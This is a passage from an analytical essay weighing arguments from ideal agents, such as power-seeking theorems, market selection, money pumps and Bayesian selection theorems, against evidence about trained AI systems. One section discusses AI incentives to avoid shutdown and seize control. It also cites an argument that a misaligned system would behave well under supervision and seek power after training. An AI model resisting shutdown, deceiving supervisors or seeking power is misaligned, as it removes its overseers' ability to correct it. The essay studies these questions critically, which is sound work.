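They also show that small errors in the observed policy lead to small errors in the inferred reward only if very different rewards always produce noticeably different policies. No continuous behavioral model satisfies this condition when the learner must consider every reward function of some fixed size. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of distance between rewards ignores how strong preferences are. If a person chooses tea over coffee 50.1 percent of the time, a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. The measure treats that reversal as the largest possible mistake, even though the person would be almost as happy with coffee.

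These theorems are consistent with the positive result of Hong and colleagues, who assume that only one reward function fits best, which excludes alternatives like the invented value of the room. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate that assumption. They suggest restricting the rewards the learner considers, which can remove the bad cases. For example, if the person is known to care about only one particular kind of transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the restricted set must still contain the person's true reward function, which is the grain-of-truth condition applied to a model of human goals.

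## Power-seeking theorems and the assumption of optimal policies

Almost any fixed goal gives an AI an incentive to avoid shutdown, which the off-switch game addresses. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 had already included this incentive in a broader thesis called instrumental convergence. It holds that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these are useful for so many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned a version of the thesis into theorems about Markov decision processes. The paper proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown and keep more options open.

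### What "most" means

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in one end state forever, or stay on and choose among four other end states. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the five end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them, so shutting down is best in 1 case in 5. The same is true for any five different numbers, so the probability is also 1 in 5 when the rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution.

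Turner and colleagues define "most" by a count of this kind. They take a reward function, list every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and count the arrangements in which each action is better. Most reward functions favor one action over another if, whatever the starting rewards, the first action is better in at least as many arrangements as the second. The theorems apply when the options that one action leaves open include a relabeled copy of those the other leaves open. In the small case, any of the four end states can serve as a copy of the shutdown state.

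In these theorems, a state's power is the average, over reward functions, of the best the agent can do from there. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2 and the position with four end states has power 4/5. Moving to a more powerful state is not always optimal. In one example, moving to a state with power 3/4 is best for only a third of reward functions, and moving to a state with power 2/3 is best for the rest, because the more powerful state is usually a detour.

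The long horizon is an idealization too, but a harmless one here. Suppose staying on means spending one step in a corridor, with a random reward of its own, before reaching the four end states. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutting down is best with probability

$$1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{2} - \frac{4\gamma}{5} = 0.5 - 0.3\gamma.$$

The figure is 50 percent for an agent that cares only about the next step, 35 percent at a discount factor of 0.5, and 20.3 percent at 0.99. It approaches 20 percent smoothly as the agent becomes more patient.

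### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. These states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 16 states and staying out of it leads to four other states, then entering Dreamland is best in 16 cases out of 20.

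Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the theorems predict behavior, designers can remove the danger by telling their AI about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the 16 states are much the same and value them similarly, then the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the original argument about shutdown also fails.

The second option is surely the right one, and it shows how much depends on which states the agent's goals treat differently.

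| End states after shutdown | End states after staying on | Shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 16, valued independently | 4 | 80% |
| 16, all valued alike | 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 4, all valued alike | 50% |

The theory of Markov decision processes doesn't determine which row is right. A modeler can split one state into 16 without changing anything about the machine, as long as each new state behaves as the old one did. If the modeler then draws rewards independently for each state, the new states together get 16 chances at the highest reward instead of one. The old rule of assigning equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about has the same problem, since the answer changes with how one lists the possibilities.

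A defender of the theorems can argue that an AI really can bring about more varied outcomes while it is running. If it cares about factories, proofs or patients, many of the outcomes it can produce will differ in those respects, whereas counting one sheep or another affects none of them. This is plausible, but it depends on what AI systems care about, so it needs evidence about their goals. An AI that cared only about whether it obeyed its operators would sort the same outcomes into two groups, obedient and disobedient.

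### Agents that fall short of optimal

Richard Ngo, who had doubted that there is an ideal of rationality to start from, also objected to reasoning from optimal policies. He asked Alexander Turner, who led the work on the theorems, in an online exchange what the optimal policy for a human would be. It would presumably be the best possible arrangement of neurons for leaving descendants, and a person who had it would be born knowing an enormous amount. We learn nothing from this about how people behave. Turner answered that the optimum is easier to analyze, and that one can start with a spherical cow and then ask which differences from real cows matter. Ngo replied that this cow had infinite weight, and that the model seemed to show it rolling downhill when it was really swallowing the hill.

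Turner and colleagues had themselves cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) then replaced the assumption of optimality with retargetability, which means roughly that changing the parameters of a decision procedure, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. If every parameter setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ distinct rearrangements that lead to staying on, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement, then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown. In the small case, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of each of the other four states gives the ratio of 96 to 24.

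Optimality is unnecessary here because any rule that picks an end state according to the rewards alone will pick shutdown one time in five, on average, across the 120 arrangements. The arrangements treat all five end states alike, so the rule must pick each equally often. This holds whether the rule picks the best state, the worst state, a random state or any state that is good enough. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can die to a ghost or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. When utilities of 10, 5 and 0 are assigned to these three outcomes, a player that maximizes utility avoids the ghost in four of the six possible arrangements, and so does a player that minimizes it.

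Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem that extends the power-seeking result from optimal policies to policies within some margin of optimal. In the small case, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that settles for anything within 0.05 of the best would accept shutdown at most 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for an optimal agent.

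The agent does need enough competence to choose among outcomes. An agent that picks its first move at random shuts down half the time, no matter how many states the other move leads to. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult video game in which DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room. None of the rewards they consider changes that, so DQN is not retargetable toward the rest of the game. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, probably is. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, since people want methods that can train an agent for many different tasks.

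This makes the result very robust, but in a way that should worry anyone who wants to use it as a forecast. Four of the five outcomes come after staying on, so a system that picks outcomes at random "seeks power" as often as a perfect optimizer does. These decision rules all produce the result because they share that count, so their agreement doesn't test whether real goals are spread across outcomes in the way the count assumes. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that shuts down regardless of its parameters, because such an agent is not retargetable.

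### Goals that fit the training

Developers train an AI rather than giving it a randomly chosen reward function, and the training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to account for this by considering all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and for reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

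Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation where it can either shut down or go on to states it never visited in training. Rearranging the rewards of unvisited states doesn't affect training, so each rearranged reward function still fits. If the agent could go on to reach and keep revisiting any of $n$ states, and it discounts the future little enough, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the reward functions that fit the training favor avoiding shutdown. This minimum is 80 percent with four such states and 99 percent with 99.

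Krakovna and Kramar list the simplifying assumptions behind this conclusion, including that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation. The conclusion depends most on the assumption that training picks a goal at random from the set, with every goal equally likely. This amounts to assuming that what the agent learned doesn't affect what it wants in new states. CoinRun suggests otherwise. By definition, nearly all the reward functions in the set fit the training and are arbitrary everywhere else, but when the agent generalized wrongly, it still acted on one of the two simple goals that a person would have guessed, not on an arbitrary one.

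Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right to call the focus on optimal policies misguided, that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree", and that the mistake had made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting when applied to the goals inside a planning agent, expressed in terms of the agent's own representation of the world. On that reading, one counts learned goals, and whether Dreamland is one state or 16 depends on the agent's concepts. Learned goals are a better target, but nobody can simply write down how likely training is to produce each one, as one can list the permutations of five rewards.

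*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) starts from learned goals and argues that highly capable systems will probably acquire broad, misaligned ones. Such a system would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behavior, which would earn it high reward in training, and would seek power more openly once it noticed that training had ended. This argument does not require optimal policies, but it does require that trained models have broad goals, which experiments would have to test.

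### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Even a proof that AI systems will avoid shutdown would leave a gap before human disempowerment, as Thorstad points out. He distinguishes three claims:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- Agents with a wide range of goals are likely to pursue it.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

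Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim supports the case for catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranged values say much about a particular agent. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values helping most. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange those values rank a crime highest. That does not mean the person is law-abiding by luck, and adding more crimes to the list would not make a crime more likely. People learn their values, and he argues that an advanced AI would too. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he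 objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the AI's designers, although the designers' choices determine the outcome. He also objected that the theorems use tools too simple to describe human thought to model an AI clever enough to overpower humanity.

These points are reasons not to treat the count as a probability, but they are weaker evidence that learned values will be safe. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. A model that can explain why an act is wrong may still do something similar in the middle of a task. Turner and colleagues also anticipated part of the objection. They agree that designers try to specify good rewards, but note that rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

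In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis without Markov decision processes by asking what an agent with randomly selected desires would probably choose. Gallow finds biases rather than guarantees. According to Thorstad's summary, if one assumes little about the designers, only a few tendencies emerge: to keep options open, preserve present goals, and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow does not think these tendencies amount to seeking power over people. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

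### Power without counting states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and to Thorstad's earlier criticism. He describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it could bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the other's set in every direction, an expected utility maximizer that is not indifferent between all outcomes will choose it with probability 1. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, and Tarsney admits that these two results are elementary. But they also imply that an agent will take risks for power. Suppose an agent can now get its favorite outcome with probability 0.5, more power would raise that to 0.9, and it gets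 the worst outcome otherwise. To get that power, it will accept up to a 44 percent chance of failing and being left with the worst outcome. If its current probability is already 0.89, it will accept only about a 1 percent chance.

This approach gives the best answer to Dreamland. An agent that survives can choose to do nothing, so with a little idealization survival offers everything that shutdown does. Similarly, an agent outside Dreamland could count sheep if it wanted to. If those outcomes are available either way, giving them 16 labels adds nothing to Dreamland's appeal. The answer fails for an agent that cares about how an outcome comes about. For example, an agent that wants to comply with a shutdown request does not get what it wants by staying on and doing nothing.

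However, few real choices have this form, because most actions open some options and close others. Tarsney therefore also considers weaker notions of power, which allow relabeling of outcomes, and proves that no such notion can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents are more likely to choose. Suppose there are five outcomes, and in one position the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other four equally likely. In another, it can give one outcome of its choice a probability of 3/7, leaving the rest at 1/7 each. An agent that likes everything except one outcome does better in the first position, with an expected utility of 1 compared with 6/7. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, with 3/7 compared with 1/4. Which position has more power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

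The ranking becomes clearer near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every expected utility maximizer. Because expected utility varies continuously with the available lotteries, nearly absolute power is nearly as good. The theory is therefore most informative about an AI with a good chance of overpowering everyone else, and much less informative about an AI with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. He also notes that an agent might dislike seeking power, in which case the theory guarantees nothing about its choices.

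*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to answer Gallow without using distributions over goals. It uses premises about persistence to derive the direction of an agent's incentive, which is to treat human override as a drawback, but concedes that the size of the incentive is an open question. Thorstad's bank example depends on size, since his incentive to rob the bank is real but much weaker than his reasons not to.

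### The fragile assumption

The original theorems depend less on optimality than on their other two idealizations. In the small case, allowing near-optimal choices moved the frequency of shutdown from 20 percent to at most 25 percent, and choosing the worst state instead of the best left it at 20 percent. Ngo was still right about optimal policies, because he also objected that a trained system need not pursue its reward function at all. Correcting for that requires changing which goals are counted, which allowing a margin of error around the optimum does not do.

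The count over goals is fragile because it depends on how states are described. Redescribing shutdown as 16 states raised its share of the goals from 20 percent to 80 percent without changing the agent or its abilities. More theorems that weight every rearrangement equally cannot fix this, however many decision rules they cover. Fixing it would require evidence about which outcomes trained systems distinguish, how they extend their goals to new situations, and how strongly they avoid resisting their operators.

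Tarsney's argument from available lotteries, in its strongest form, does not depend on a count, so Dreamland does not undermine it, but it relies more heavily on expected utility maximization. It supports the conclusion that an AI has a reason to stay on if it pursues goals in the wider world, does not care how it achieves them, and would lose options by shutting down. The theorems cannot settle what share of AI systems will fit that description, and neither "most" nor 4 in 5 is an estimate of that share.

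## Whether competition removes irrational agents

Tarsney's argument, like most arguments from ideal agents, depends on an AI that maximizes expected utility. Competition might produce one even if developers don't build it on purpose. If consistent agents keep taking money or customers from inconsistent ones, eventually the only agents left might be those that behave like expected utility maximizers, however they make decisions internally. Economists have debated this claim since 1950, first about firms and then about investors.

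### Survivors and maximizers

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gas stations. An observer who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving the next day, even though none of them chose with foresight. Alchian thought economists could predict the behavior of firms in the same way, because firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the cause is skill, imitation or luck.

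Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may treat surviving firms as if they maximized their returns, even if no manager ever does the calculation, because firms that fail to maximize tend to lose resources. This claim of as-if optimization is stronger than Alchian's conclusion, and Alchian's argument does not establish it. A firm needs positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits, so it only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner in a race wins, in Alchian's words, "even if all the competitors loaf".

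Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that active competition raises the standard until only firms very close to maximum profit can stay in business. That may be true, but some firm must first find the best policy. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that competition cannot favor profit maximizers if no firm maximizes profit.

Maximizing can even bankrupt a firm. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm's owners decide how much of its earnings to take as dividends. The policy with the highest expected value for the owners caps the firm's reserves, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Firms that hold back more have some chance of surviving forever, so after a long time nearly all the survivors are firms that did not maximize.

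### Betting on a coin

The case that competition removes irrational agents is stronger in a market where people bet against one another. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) analyzes a simple example. In every round, traders buy tickets that pay out on heads and tickets that pay out on tails. All of them are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is worth the same to them however rich they are. They therefore save a fixed share of their wealth each round and divide it between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is.

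Suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. One trader knows this and puts 60 cents of each dollar on heads. Another thinks the coin is fair and puts 50 cents on each side. Heads multiplies the first trader's wealth, relative to the second's, by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore grows on average by

$$0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020$$

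per round. After 500 rounds with 300 heads, the ratio is about 24,000 times what it was. Prices follow the money. The price of a heads ticket is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 0.55 if the two are equally rich and approaches 0.60.

This happens slowly, and after 50 rounds the mistaken trader is still ahead almost a quarter of the time. Smaller mistakes last much longer because the loss shrinks with the square of the error, as it did for firms that set slightly wrong prices. A trader who believes 59 percent loses 0.0002 per round to the one who is right, and would take nearly 50,000 rounds to fall 24,000-fold behind. Competition can therefore be good at removing large errors while leaving small ones in place for longer than anyone will observe the market.

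The result does not require logarithmic utility. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that it holds whenever traders can bet on every eventuality, are equally patient and choose their savings optimally, and the economy's total resources stay within fixed bounds. Under these conditions, if some traders have correct beliefs, only traders with correct beliefs survive. The trader who thinks the coin is fair is certain that half the tosses will be heads in the long run, and so will sell any claim on the distant future that pays only if the share is 60 percent. The share does turn out to be 60 percent, so the trader has to pay out on those claims.

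### Accurate traders who lose

Patience can make up for false beliefs. In these markets, the survivors are the traders with the highest value of

$$\ln\beta - I,$$

where $\beta$ is the discount factor and $I$ is the growth in log wealth that false beliefs cost per round. Someone who thinks the coin is fair and discounts by 0.98 per round scores −0.040. Someone who knows the truth but discounts by 0.95 scores −0.051 and loses everything in the end. Being impatient is not a mistake, so competition here removes a trader with no irrational trait at all and keeps one who is wrong about the coin.

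If everyone saves at the same rate, attitudes to risk affect who wins. Sandroni credits Blume and Easley (1992) with showing that a trader who maximizes expected log wealth then ends up with everything, but that without such a trader, the one with the most accurate beliefs need not win. This is easy to calculate when a bookmaker always pays even odds on the 60 percent coin.

| Believed chance of heads | Utility of wealth $w$ | Share of money on heads | Log growth lost per round |
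|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $\ln w$ | 60% | 0 |
| 55% | $\ln w$ | 55% | 0.005 |
| 60% | $\sqrt{w}$ | 69% | 0.019 |
| 60% | $-1/w$ | 55% | 0.005 |
| 69% | $-1/w$ | 60% | 0 |

The bettor with square-root utility knows the true odds and maximizes expected utility, but after a typical 500 rounds has about a thousandth as much money as the bettor who mistakenly believes the chance of winning is 55 percent. The square-root bettor has the higher average return, 7.7 percent per round compared with 2 percent, but that average comes from rare runs of luck, and almost everyone who bets this way ends up behind the mistaken bettor.

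Gaps in the market are a more serious problem, because they can stop accurate traders from betting against inaccurate ones. Blume and Easley give an example with two traders who have the same tastes and can save only by buying one asset. The asset doubles their money each period. One trader knows this, and the other believes that it triples. Given these tastes, the accurate trader saves a quarter of their wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the true return, so the optimist's wealth relative to the other's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth after ten periods. The accurate trader made no mistake, but preferred to consume more early on. If the traders could also buy an asset that pays only when the first one doubles their money, the accurate trader could profit from the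 other's optimism.

Competition removes irrational agents in markets that meet some demanding conditions. Even in those markets, it rewards growth in wealth, which may not be what a rational agent wants.

### Dominated strategies that survive

In evolutionary models, competition does not always remove even strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever everyone else does, so no maximizer would use it. Such strategies die out in the replicator dynamic, the standard model of natural selection and of people who copy more successful people. But Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that dominated strategies survive in some games under a large class of other dynamics.

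Hofbauer and Sandholm's main example is a population playing rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2. With these payoffs the population never settles, and rock, paper and scissors become common in turn. They then add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" of scissors that does everything scissors does but always scores $d$ less. Each player occasionally considers a strategy picked at random and switches to it with a probability proportional to how much more it is scoring than the player's current one. When paper is common, a paper player who considers the twin sees a large improvement and switches, without checking whether scissors would score even higher. When $d$ is 0.31, the twin's share of the population repeatedly reaches at least 10 percent. When $d$ is 0.66, about two-thirds of the value of a win, the share still repeatedly reaches at least 1 percent.

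If the population settled down, the twin, a slightly worse copy of another strategy, would disappear, since even simple rules find the best strategy once payoffs stop changing. The proof that the twin can survive assumes only four mild conditions, roughly that behavior changes smoothly with payoffs, that better strategies tend to grow, that players keep adjusting while a better strategy is available, and that they sometimes try strategies nobody is using.

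Pure copying breaks the last condition, but the result that it eliminates dominated strategies is structurally unstable. If the twin is exactly as good as scissors, copying keeps the ratio between them constant, so any small additional force in the dynamics can determine how that ratio changes. Hofbauer and Sandholm mixed 90 percent copying with 10 percent trying strategies at random, and a slightly inferior twin survived. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, found that dominated strategies can survive even under copying alone. If a player meets two people using scissors and one using the twin, and picks at random between the two strategies rather than among the three people, the twin has a one-in-two chance of being considered instead of one in three. This advantage for rare strategies can outweigh a lower payoff.

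Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether evolution made people maximizers. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that natural selection favored low-effort heuristics, such as using only the single most informative cue to decide, because they are fast and work well in the environments people evolved in. In 2011, the philosopher Armin Schulz objected that nobody knows enough about those environments to say whether the argument's premises are true. This objection applies equally to the claim that evolution must have favored maximizers.

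Some choices that look inconsistent may also benefit the animal making them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2014 work on animals that gather as much food as possible by making circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. The available options can indicate which others will soon appear or vanish, so an animal's best choice between two foods can depend on what else is there.

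### Pumping money out of an agent

In the version of the argument that AI researchers use most, an opponent directly exploits an agent's inconsistent preferences through a procedure called a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples, and starts with an apple. It will pay a cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It then has an apple again but is three cents poorer. These preferences come from AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*

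This pump works only on an agent that does not look ahead. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance, and knows that refusing one ends the trading. It can see that if it holds the pear, it will take the last trade. The second offer is then a choice between keeping the quince and ending up with an apple, three cents poorer. It prefers the quince, so it stops there, having paid one cent for a fruit it likes better than the one it had. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) therefore sets a stricter test, which requires the agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew the offers in advance.

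Many writers on AI safety concluded from arguments like this that, by certain theorems, any agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer is liable to choose a dominated strategy. They reasoned that advanced AI would avoid such strategies and would therefore maximize expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems people cite and found that none of them proves the first claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

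An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone with no preference between them may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg, whereas an indifferent person would then prefer the egg. Gaps could matter for safety, because an agent with a suitable gap between shutting down and staying on would have no reason to give up even a little to stay on.

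There is also a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Someone who owns the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg, losing the dollar. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to swap the album for the egg alone. Suppose the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backward from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Then this policy protects it from every pump of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference.

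Defenders of coherence arguments replied that the theorems still matter when combined with money-pump arguments for their assumptions. They also objected that Thornley's policy requires memory and foresight, and that an agent following it with only one gap behaves almost exactly like an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed about the single gap but noted that an agent can have many gaps and may then behave quite differently. He also granted that a search for the most powerful possible agent could well end up close to a maximizer, but he rejected the claim that the threat of exploitation would push an existing powerful agent to become one.

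A money pump does not show whether training tends to produce near-maximizers, but some selection theorems bear on that question. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales also concludes that the argument from exploitation fails, though he thinks the way it fails is informative about how to model advanced AI. An agent needs protection only from money pumps that someone uses against it, and the easiest protection may be to notice that it is getting poorer and stop trading.

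### Fixing one fault at a time

Even where competition punishes inconsistency, it tends to punish particular inconsistencies one at a time. Economists have a general reason to doubt that this leads steadily toward the ideal. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved their general theory of second best, which says that if one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting all the others is not generally the best option.

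The coin bettors show how this happens. One of them has utility $-1/w$, which makes for very cautious betting, and also wrongly believes that heads comes up 69 percent of the time. The caution offsets the false belief, so the bettor puts 60 percent on heads, the share that makes wealth grow fastest. Correcting only the belief lowers the share to 55 percent. After a typical 500 rounds, the corrected bettor has about one-twelfth the wealth of one who kept the error.

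Something similar is true of inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a person will buy or sell, for 60 cents each, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. An opponent can sell this person both tickets for $1.20 and pay back only $1, so the person is sure to lose 20 cents. Suppose the person will also buy or sell for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if tomorrow's match is off, which happens exactly when it rains. If the person cuts the price of the rain ticket to 40 cents, the rain and dry prices add up to $1. But an opponent can now buy a rain ticket from the person for 40 cents and sell them a match ticket for 60 cents, so the sure loss is still 20 cents. Cutting all three prices to 55 cents leaves the rain and dry prices inconsistent but halves the sure loss to 10 cents.

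Julia Staffel, a philosopher who has studied how to measure degrees of incoherence, argues that thinkers who cannot be fully coherent still benefit from becoming more coherent, provided that their beliefs move toward coherence together and in the right direction. Correcting a single belief does not guarantee this benefit. If an opponent keeps exploiting one inconsistency in an AI, its developers have a reason to fix that inconsistency. Whether the fix brings the AI's other choices closer to those of an expected utility maximizer depends on what else it changes.

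## What low error forces a trained system to represent

Training shapes a network by reducing its measured error, before competition or exploitation can affect it. A selection theorem proves that any system performing well enough on a set of tasks must have a certain internal structure or behavior. If such a theorem showed that every network with low enough error shares some feature of the ideal agent, theorists could rely on that feature without looking inside the network. Selection theorems assume success at tasks, which is what developers train for, whereas money-pump arguments assume a threat of exploitation that an AI may never face.

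### Forecasting an unfamiliar coin

The simplest result concerns prediction. Suppose a network forecasts coin flips, and every training sequence comes from a new coin with a random bias. The log loss on each flip is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the network gave to the side that came up. A forecast of one half always gives a loss of one bit. The network can learn from training how biases vary across coins, but not the bias of the next coin.

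The forecast with the lowest expected loss is the Bayesian mixture. It averages the forecasts for all possible coins, and a coin counts for more if it is common in training and fits the flips so far. If all biases $\theta$ are equally likely, a particular sequence of three heads and one tail has probability

$$\int_0^1 \theta^3(1-\theta)\,d\theta = \frac{1}{20},$$

and the same sequence followed by another head has probability 1/30. The mixture therefore gives the next head a probability of (1/30)/(1/20), or 2/3. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the general rule is $(1+h)/(2+n)$.

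Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, give a short proof that nothing beats the mixture. Among all training sequences that begin with the same flips $x$, the mixture $Q_B$ matches the true frequency of each next outcome $b$. Any other forecast $q$ therefore has an expected excess loss of

$$\sum_b Q_B(b\mid x)\,\log_2\frac{Q_B(b\mid x)}{q(b\mid x)}.$$

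The excess loss is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Hong and colleagues used to compare models of a person. It is therefore zero only for the mixture. After three heads in four flips, a forecaster who uses the observed frequency of 3/4 loses an extra 0.025 bits on the next flip, and one who stays at 1/2 loses an extra 0.082 bits.

A network whose loss is close to the minimum must also make forecasts close to the Bayesian ones. For coin flips, if the loss exceeds the minimum by an average of $L$ bits, the forecast probability differs from the Bayesian one by at most $\sqrt{L\ln 2/2}$ on average. For an excess of 0.001 bits, this limit is 1.9 percentage points.

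But the guarantee covers only the average loss. In a situation that comes up once in a million predictions, a network could assign a 1 percent probability to something that happens 99 percent of the time, and its average loss would rise by less than 0.00001 bits.

### Tests on small networks

A network may be unable to represent the best forecast, or training may fail to find it. Ortega and colleagues set out the theory in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested it in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) by training small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with a pair of slot machines. The trained networks' predictions and winnings almost exactly matched those of Bayes-optimal agents.

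Mikulik and colleagues also compared the networks' memory with the records an optimal agent would keep. On some of the slot machine tasks, for example, those records are just counts of each machine's wins and losses. They trained a second network to translate between the records and the first network's memory, and the translation was usually accurate. But it was often about as accurate for an untrained network, perhaps because even random connections preserve enough of the input to reconstruct the counts. The match in memory is therefore weaker evidence than the match in behavior.

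Agarwal and colleagues used tasks that a network cannot solve by memorizing. In one, each sequence follows a new code that matches 20 input symbols one-to-one with 20 output symbols. After 17 pairs, three output symbols are left, so the correct prediction gives each a probability of one third. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, far more than the 100,000 examples the networks trained on. Small transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, came within about a thousandth of a bit of the correct uncertainty, while the errors of simpler feed-forward networks of similar size were orders of magnitude larger.

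Architecture mattered in other tasks too. When a network had to recall which of 16 items went with a given cue, transformers were always right, but the type of recurrent network Mikulik and colleagues had used did no better than chance. Low loss implies Bayesian forecasts, but a given network is not guaranteed to reach low loss.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, made the test harder by giving the sequences a hidden structure. Each of 16 symbols stood for a pair of independent variables, and the table linking symbols to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, an ideal Bayesian predictor lost 0.038 bits per symbol compared with a predictor that knew everything about the sequence. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs lost 0.124. Two-layer transformers lost 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, so they gained nothing from the hidden structure. Eight-layer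 transformers with more training lost 0.040.

Their most convincing result came from making the transformers fail. They trained them on sequences with a fixed table of 64 symbols, then shuffled the symbols without retraining. From the training distribution and the shuffled sequences' statistics alone, they calculated that a Bayesian predictor that kept its old assumptions would keep losing 2.24 bits per symbol on one kind of sequence. The transformer lost 2.31. Good performance could have many explanations, but it is hard to see why a network would fail by nearly the calculated amount unless it was doing something close to the Bayesian calculation.

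### The wrong prior

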